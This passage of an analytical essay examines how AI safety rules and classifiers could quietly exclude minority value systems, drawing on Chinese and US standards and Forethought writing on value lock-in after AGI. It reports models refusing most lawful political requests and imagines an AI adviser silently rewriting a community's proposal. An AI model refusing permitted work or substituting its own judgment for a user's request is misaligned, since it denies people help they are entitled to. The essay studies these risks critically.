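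A different objection is that rules about refusal come too late to matter. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that language models absorb minority ways of thinking instead of censoring them. Training on the internet makes the majority's assumptions the default, and later adjustments change a model's output more than what it learned in training. A religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum therefore also brings in secular Western reasoning. The school can choose its own library books, but it can't afford to train its own large model. No one has refused the school anything, so a law that regulates refusals or discriminatory decisions would not help it.

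This account plausibly describes a harm that no list of forbidden content would reveal, but it is less convincing about what regulators can control. Abiri and Towfigh write that current laws govern what AI systems do and not how companies build them, but the Chinese standard sets limits on training data source by source and requires several sources for each language and type of data. Regulators can therefore intervene in training, and could use that power to protect minority texts or to remove them.

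### When AI itself is the threat

The US order presents human ideas as a danger to AI. In 2026 officials and campaigners also declare AI itself a danger to people. The declared threat is then a technology, the measures fall mainly on its developers, and no community has to answer an accusation about its beliefs. A warning that AI could cause human extinction is therefore not evidence that anyone has declared a rival value system an enemy. It could still justify filters that officials later use for other purposes, as happened with the visa database.

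Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined what governments do after they have come to treat AI as a threat. They collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, and had a program record which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. They then measured how closely pairs of terms were linked, using the formula

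log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ) / −log p(x, y)

p(x) and p(y) are the shares of 15-word windows that contain the terms x and y, respectively, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. The result is 1 if the terms always appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict.

The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the US texts (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). The terms with the best-connected neighbours concerned checks such as "conformity assessment" in the EU texts, areas such as education, employment and finance in the US texts, and generated content and its labelling in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies a product, the United States manages the risks of a system, and China controls a flow of information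 to keep society stable.

The American result is fragile because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". The published scores imply about 2,000 windows in the US texts, of which 280 contain "safety", so chance would have put the two terms together in only about two windows. But if the window moves one word at a time, a single use of "robustness" would appear in 15 windows, so the finding may rest on one sentence. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the EU texts, so that link is much better supported. The US documents also include Biden's order, which was no longer in force for most of 2025.

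The Chinese result agrees with the safety standard, where most of the tests concern what a model writes. This matters for exclusion because a regulator who defines safety as stable public opinion has much more reason to filter beliefs than one who defines it as machines not injuring people. Both would use the word "safety", so someone who reads only the headings could miss the difference.

### From the text to the filter

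Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts describe an ideal and may not match what officials do. The warning applies to company policies too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards while they rush to release new models, and that the standards committee has become less transparent. The 2025 standard, for instance, appeared on the committee's website about two months after the authorities issued it.

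The published text may also leave out the most important choices. The Chinese standard sets the number of keywords but does not list them. Companies have to describe a service's limitations to its users and summarise its models and algorithms, but they don't have to disclose the keyword library or the test questions. The rules on training data also don't require a developer to tell a website's owner that the site failed the 5 percent check. A community that reads the standard carefully could learn how the filter is supposed to work, but not whether it has excluded any of the community's material.

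The Chinese standard allows a model to refuse no more than 5 percent of permitted questions, which include questions about China's political system. But the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 86 percent of requests for help with lawful politics in China. These models may still have complied with the standard, because each company writes its own permitted questions and can ask about the constitution without ever asking for help with a petition. To check whether a company complied, an investigator would need its question bank and the record of its model's answers.

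## Reasoning about the future: would rival values be declared enemies or filtered out?

Under the Chinese standard, a company should update its keyword library every week, so a term it blocks by mistake need not stay blocked for long. A filter would matter much more if it affected an irreversible choice. No court files or test results can yet show whether advanced AI will create such choices, so this section can only examine arguments about it.

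The most detailed arguments come from researchers who study how values could become locked in. They don't use the Paris School's work or ask whether exclusion would come through a public declaration or through administrative routine. Connecting their premises to securitization theory is an inference they haven't made, and a reader could accept everything they write about lock-in and still reject it.

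### How values could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Forethought is a research group that studies how to handle very fast AI progress.

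Past rulers who wanted to make their values permanent had two problems. A written constitution doesn't record what its authors would have thought about situations they never imagined, and the people who enforce it die, change their minds or rebel. An institution built on AGI could store its values as one or more digital minds that can judge new cases. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. When a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, whose values would not have drifted. It could also give several copies different summaries of the facts and compare their answers. Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise mutiny.

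Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are more confident that the information would survive than that the AI systems would stay loyal as they learned new things. They also think some stability could be good, for example if an institution protected basic rights or allowed changes only through voting or moral reflection.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how early choices could last even if nobody set up such an institution. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners might keep it indefinitely. Governments could allocate star systems first come, first served, by auction, or according to some principle of fairness. Each method would favour different people, and the result might be permanent.

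Power can also become permanent in steps. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests that a world that at first agreed on only a few minimal moral norms could end up with far more of its values fixed in the same way.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also ask whether people who never come to agree about values could still each get most of what they want. They imagine a society in which most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would regard the result as close to ideal.

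Trades like this work best between groups that want different things. Two groups that care about worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade is also harder if every group wants as many resources as possible and has its own exact idea of how to use them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if very good futures are hard to reach by accident, compromise is the most likely way to get to one.

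The essay lists three obstacles relevant to exclusion. If only a few people hold power, many views will have nobody to bargain for them. Some groups may use threats. And a majority with the power to decide could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values above everything else. A short summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, compares such a ban to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. For someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, those laws arguably forbid the best things they could buy.

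### Four places where a filter could exclude

Suppose the invented religious community that rejects technical life extension offers to give up its claim to everything else in exchange for one valley where nobody uses life extension. This should be an easy bargain because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, some outlooks need so few resources to be almost fully satisfied that including them takes very little from the rest of the world. The community could still fail to get its valley at several points, without anyone attacking it.

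A rival set of values first has to count as a party to an agreement. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026), Moorhouse considers who should be allowed to make very early agreements. His main example is a deal between the United States and China before either knows which will dominate. Each has 10 units of resources, the winner of a race would have 10,000, and the loser would have 1. If each side values every doubling of its resources equally, an even chance of winning is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). An agreement to take 5,000 each is therefore far better for both, but the eventual winner loses its reason to agree once it knows it will win.

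The timing is a problem for anyone who isn't part of the negotiations. If a small community gains recognition after the great powers have divided everything, there may be nothing left for it to negotiate, even though it has the right to bargain.

For private agreements, Moorhouse suggests a demanding test of whether people understand the stakes, ideally one that also screens for wisdom and good judgement. He wants to protect people from a mistake like the one many Russians made in the 1990s, when they sold their vouchers for shares of the national wealth almost immediately, for trivial sums. But an examiner who believes that no wise person would turn down a longer life would fail every member of the community. Moorhouse acknowledges that strict safeguards would keep out many people who wanted to take part, and he compares the difficulty of setting the standard to disputes over consent to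 euthanasia.

If the community passes, it needs somebody to draft its proposal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI delegates to spend enormous effort finding bargains that people would miss, so a group without a willing delegate would lose many of the gains from trade. Current models already refuse some lawful political requests, including help with petitions. Instead of refusing, a future adviser might classify the plan for the valley as a danger to children and offer a draft under which any resident can have the treatment on request. That draft may be better, but it isn't what the community wanted to propose. The other parties would never see the original plan, so it would be excluded without anyone having to argue or vote against it.

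Finnveden and colleagues describe a more deliberate version of this filter. An institution that was very afraid of changing its values could build weak AI systems to recognise any argument that had caused trouble and keep its other systems away from it. It might even stop philosophical progress altogether, and could then go on pursuing values that careful thought would show to be incoherent. The filter would block arguments much as antivirus software blocks malicious files, so no one would have to identify the people who made them or call those people dangerous.

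A proposal that passes the drafting stage may then face a review of how the community would use its resources. Moorhouse suggests that society could limit such uses to prevent outcomes like weapons, or what other people regard as major harms or wrongs. Most people can agree on what a weapon is, but they may disagree about what counts as a major wrong. If everyone else expects to live for 800 years, they may regard raising a child to die at 80 as one of the worst wrongs. Reviewers could then reject the valley's proposal under a rule meant to prevent torture.

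The comparison with drug laws only partly supports the case for quiet exclusion, because governments did more to ban recreational drugs than add them to a schedule. In 1971 President Richard Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one" and asked for a new offensive against it. The drug schedules are routine now, but declarations of a threat did much to support them.

The remaining place where rival values could be filtered out is the training of successors. MacAskill expects the great majority of future beings to be AI systems, whose preferences their designers will choose. He recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation can build the next one to agree with it.

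An essay from Forethought on handing control to AI distinguishes between systems that roughly mirror human values and systems that think carefully about ethics for themselves. The first kind would probably give the community's outlook very little weight, since so few people hold it. The second kind might consider it, but only if no pretraining filter had removed its arguments.

This exclusion would be the hardest to reverse, because if no successor held the community's view, no one would ask for the valley. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much of the progress against discrimination happened because the people who suffered from it protested and organised. But designers could make digital beings that never complain, even about servitude that is bad for them.

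The Paris School's account applies to only some of this, when an examiner, adviser or reviewer is guarding against some harm and the community has to show that it is harmless. An auction that the community can't afford to enter would not be security work, because it would exclude the community for being poor without treating it as a danger.

### What four filters do together

The four filters can have a large effect even if none of them is strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that communities with unusual outlooks submit 1,000 proposals and communities with conventional outlooks submit another 1,000. Each filter passes 80 percent of the proposals that reach it from the first group and 98 percent of those from the second.

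| Proposals remaining after | Unusual outlooks | Conventional outlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is a party | 800 | 980 |
| Drafting | 640 | 960 |
| Review of uses | 512 | 941 |
| Training of successors | 410 | 922 |

About 41 percent of the unusual proposals pass all four filters (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 92 percent of the conventional ones. Each operator can truthfully report that its filter accepts four out of five unusual proposals, even though the four filters together reject most of them.

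Auditing one filter at a time could miss this. Under guidelines that American employment regulators adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the most successful group's. Each filter in the example would narrowly pass this check, because 80 is about 82 percent of 98, but the whole sequence would fail badly, because 41 is only about 44 percent of 92.

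The calculation assumes that the filters are independent, meaning that passing one does not change a proposal's chances at the next. If all four filters rejected the same proposals, the first would remove 200, the other three would remove none, and 80 percent would survive. Real filters would probably fall somewhere in between, since current guardrails agree with one another only in part. If the filters made identical decisions on half of the proposals and independent decisions on the other half, about 60 percent would survive.

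More proposals survive when the filters agree, but those that fail are less likely to be helped by a second attempt. Suppose every community may try each filter twice. If a filter's mistakes are random, the second attempt raises the chance of passing it from 80 to 96 percent, and the chance of passing all four to about 85 percent. If the filters always reject the same proposals, a second attempt achieves nothing. An appeal also achieves nothing if the body hearing it uses the original classifier or another trained on the same examples.

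Using several independent reviewers could reduce wrongful rejections. If five reviewers each wrongly reject a proposal 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will wrongly reject it only about 6 percent of the time. Five copies of one AI model that make the same mistakes would still wrongly reject it 20 percent of the time. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting among AI systems to eliminate changes in values that are effectively random, but a vote doesn't protect against a bias that all the voters share.

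The example treats the last filter like the others, which is probably too generous. A company might train millions of successors on one collection of text. If that collection left out the community's writings, all of those successors would lack them, and the community's chance would depend on a single decision.

### The case for routine exclusion

Under the Copenhagen account, a leader declares a threat because he or she needs other people's consent. Soldiers have to obey, parliament has to fund the measures, and the public has to tolerate them. Advanced AI could remove much of this need. If AI systems run the police and the army, a government can act against a group without persuading any officers that the group is dangerous.

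The public might also have no objection, in which case rulers would not need to declare an enemy. MacAskill thinks that a dictatorship after AGI might not have to watch its citizens, because it could have designed them to support it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a less extreme version in an interview published by 80,000 Hours. Her interviewer, Qureshi, says she thinks a small elite could gain extreme power through AI without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Hadshar imagines elections continuing while a few oligarchs make the important decisions and influence what people believe. Most people go along with it because they are getting rich.

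This argument shows that rulers could do without declaring a threat, but not that they would filter anything. A ruler who needs nobody's consent also has less reason to be discreet. Finnveden and colleagues go further, arguing that an institution with secure, loyal AI systems would have little reason to restrict what the rest of the population thinks, because ideas could not threaten it. They allow for exceptions, such as AI systems that stay loyal only if they never encounter certain arguments, but consider this unlikely.

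Their argument is a serious objection to the idea that fear would lead a dominant government to filter beliefs. It is weaker against filters that exist for other reasons. Today's developers block too much partly because a harmful answer may hurt them more than an unnecessary refusal. A company that kept this habit when drafting agreements could exclude the religious community without feeling threatened by it.

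Defaults are another reason to expect routine exclusion. Nobody has to defend a category that is already in the software, whereas removing it takes effort and makes somebody responsible for the consequences. Database entries and emergency laws have outlasted the reasons for them. After AGI, a default could last much longer, because an institution could keep restoring its systems to an approved version that includes the category.

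Finally, the people excluded might not find out. A traveller on the No Fly List finds out at the airport and can then sue. The community whose adviser quietly rewrote its proposal might believe that the other parties had seen its original plan and turned it down.

### The case against

Rulers have often tried openly to destroy rival beliefs. MacAskill lists several cases to show that powerful people try to entrench their values when they can. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in which about 200,000 of them died. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people. The victims of these campaigns knew the authorities regarded them as enemies.

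These examples support the view that future rulers would name their rivals, but they are not a fair sample. Historians can easily find a crusade, but a sect that faded because nobody would copy its books may have left no trace. Earlier rulers also needed crowds, informers and executioners, and a ruler with loyal AI systems would not. Even Elizabeth's campaign was partly routine, since the Act of Uniformity penalised people for missing Anglican services.

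A stronger objection is that the stakes would be hard to hide. Visa rules attract little attention because each decision affects one traveller. A plan to divide up the solar system, or to fix the values of all future AI, would affect everyone, and newspapers, churches and rival governments would want to know the details. Some people are already trying to start discussion of such questions early. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists the governance of deep space, the character of AI systems and a regime of AI rights among its priorities.

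The people in charge may also lose by excluding others. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that the gains from trade grow as more people share power, because many people can then jointly pay for things that all of them value a little. A government that filtered out small communities would have fewer partners for such bargains, but it might not notice the loss because nobody could count the bargains its advisers never drafted.

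Someone would also have to authorise the categories. The Chinese list of 31 risks and the American order against "woke AI" both have authors and dates, and companies weakened the American rules by objecting to drafts. A rule for dividing the resources of space would presumably need at least as much approval. But approving a broad phrase such as "major harms" doesn't settle which cases a classifier will put under it. Alibaba's guardrail labelled a harmless request about Taiwan's president "controversial", though perhaps nobody had decided that it should.

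AI could also help the people who are excluded. A capable AI could write and submit 100 pairs of proposals that differed only in the outlook behind them. At the pass rates in the example, about 20 proposals with one outlook would be refused and about 2 with the other, a difference far too large to be luck. A small community could never have afforded this test when it needed human experts.

This is the best argument against the idea that the excluded would never know, but it depends on several conditions. The operator has to let outsiders submit test proposals. The advocate must not share the filter's blind spots, as it might if one company had trained both. There must also still be a community that holds the excluded outlook, and it has to suspect that it is being excluded and then find a court or government willing to act on the result.

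Rivals could also lose out without being declared enemies or filtered out. In a podcast episode described in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's capacity to launch things into orbit, and whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. A rival that can't reach orbit would lose its share of the solar system even if no one called it a threat and no classifier rejected it.

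The two cases are easier to reconcile if they apply to different rivals. Somebody else's software can't filter out a great power with its own AI and army. Leaders who dislike its values have to bargain with it or prepare their public for a conflict, and preparing the public usually involves calling it a threat. A small religious community can't endanger anyone, so leaders have little to gain from a speech against it, and a filter could remove it without anybody noticing. The UN watchlist shows a similar difference, since Syria's new president left it without having to apply to the Ombudsperson.

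Routine exclusion therefore seems most likely for small, weak groups and for beings that don't exist yet, and declared exclusion for groups that could fight back. Declared exclusion can also lead to routine exclusion, as it did in European migration control, if officials reuse filters built against a declared danger on beliefs that the declaration didn't cover.

### Values that depend on harming others

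Some exclusion would be justified. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off, but here Bob would prefer that Alice had never existed, whether or not he pays.

Threats could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose a unit of resources used to cause suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If people used 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99 percent well, the harm would slightly outweigh the good (100 against 99). The ratio is invented, but several moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such threats are worth trying hard to prevent, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. They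 aren't sure that a legal system able to do this reliably would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

A rule against threats can apply to everybody, whatever their values. It would stop Alice from threatening the animals and an animal lover from threatening something Alice cares about, but both could still bargain honestly. A person who enjoys the suffering of others is harder to accommodate, because that person wants the harm itself. Others could still refuse to supply victims while letting the person describe or defend the desire.

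Threats are hard to recognise. A community that says it will leave an agreement unless it gets its valley is bargaining hard but not making a threat, because its departure would leave the others no worse off than if it had never joined. A company that politely mentions what might happen to a rival's animals could be making a real threat. A classifier trained on angry language would probably flag the community and miss the company. It should instead compare what each party proposes to do with what would have happened if that party had not been involved, which is much harder than detecting hostile words.

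The rulers who control the filter would also have a motive to label a rival's ordinary demands as extortion in order to exclude it. They may also be the people most likely to make threats. MacAskill suspects that global dictators would be unusually likely to have traits such as sadism and psychopathy, and a filter they operated would do little to protect others from them.

### A published rule or an open declaration

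If some outlooks or methods have to be excluded, those responsible could publish a rule and allow appeals, or they could openly declare a threat. The rule is usually safer for the people affected. Knowing that they had been declared enemies did not save the Cathars. A rule can forbid one kind of conduct without inviting hatred of everyone who shares a belief, and anyone wrongly caught by it can appeal.

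An important advantage of openly declaring a threat is that an audience can reject the declaration. A published rule can stay in force for decades because it is too dull to argue about. It also protects people less than it appears to if appeals go back to the same kind of classifier, or if people have to prove they are harmless without knowing what counted against them. In 2008 Kadi was given the reasons for his sanctions listing, but a court did not insist on evidence until 2013.

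Publishing everything could cause harm too. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that little has been written publicly about threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. So an operator might have good reason to keep the exact tests secret. The Dutch government kept the SyRI model secret for a similar reason, and a court then couldn't check how it worked. As a compromise, the operator could publish the rule and its refusal rates, and let an independent examiner see the tests.

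Appeals could also come much later than they do today. Moorhouse suggests letting a future AI model cancel an early agreement if it finds that somebody badly misjudged the terms, given what people could have known at the time. He also cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. An exclusion could similarly have an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to argue for it again. This would help against the gradual hardening that MacAskill describes, although a government that had used the 30 years to entrench itself might renew the rule.

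A narrow published rule with an independent appeal and an expiry date therefore seems better than a declaration against a group. A declaration may in turn be better than a secret filter, at least where people are free to reject it. But if designers left an outlook out of every successor, an appeal or an expiry date would not protect it, because nobody who held it would remain to appeal or to oppose the rule's renewal. Protecting it would mean keeping its arguments in the training data, or keeping some people who believe them, before anyone knew whether the arguments were right.
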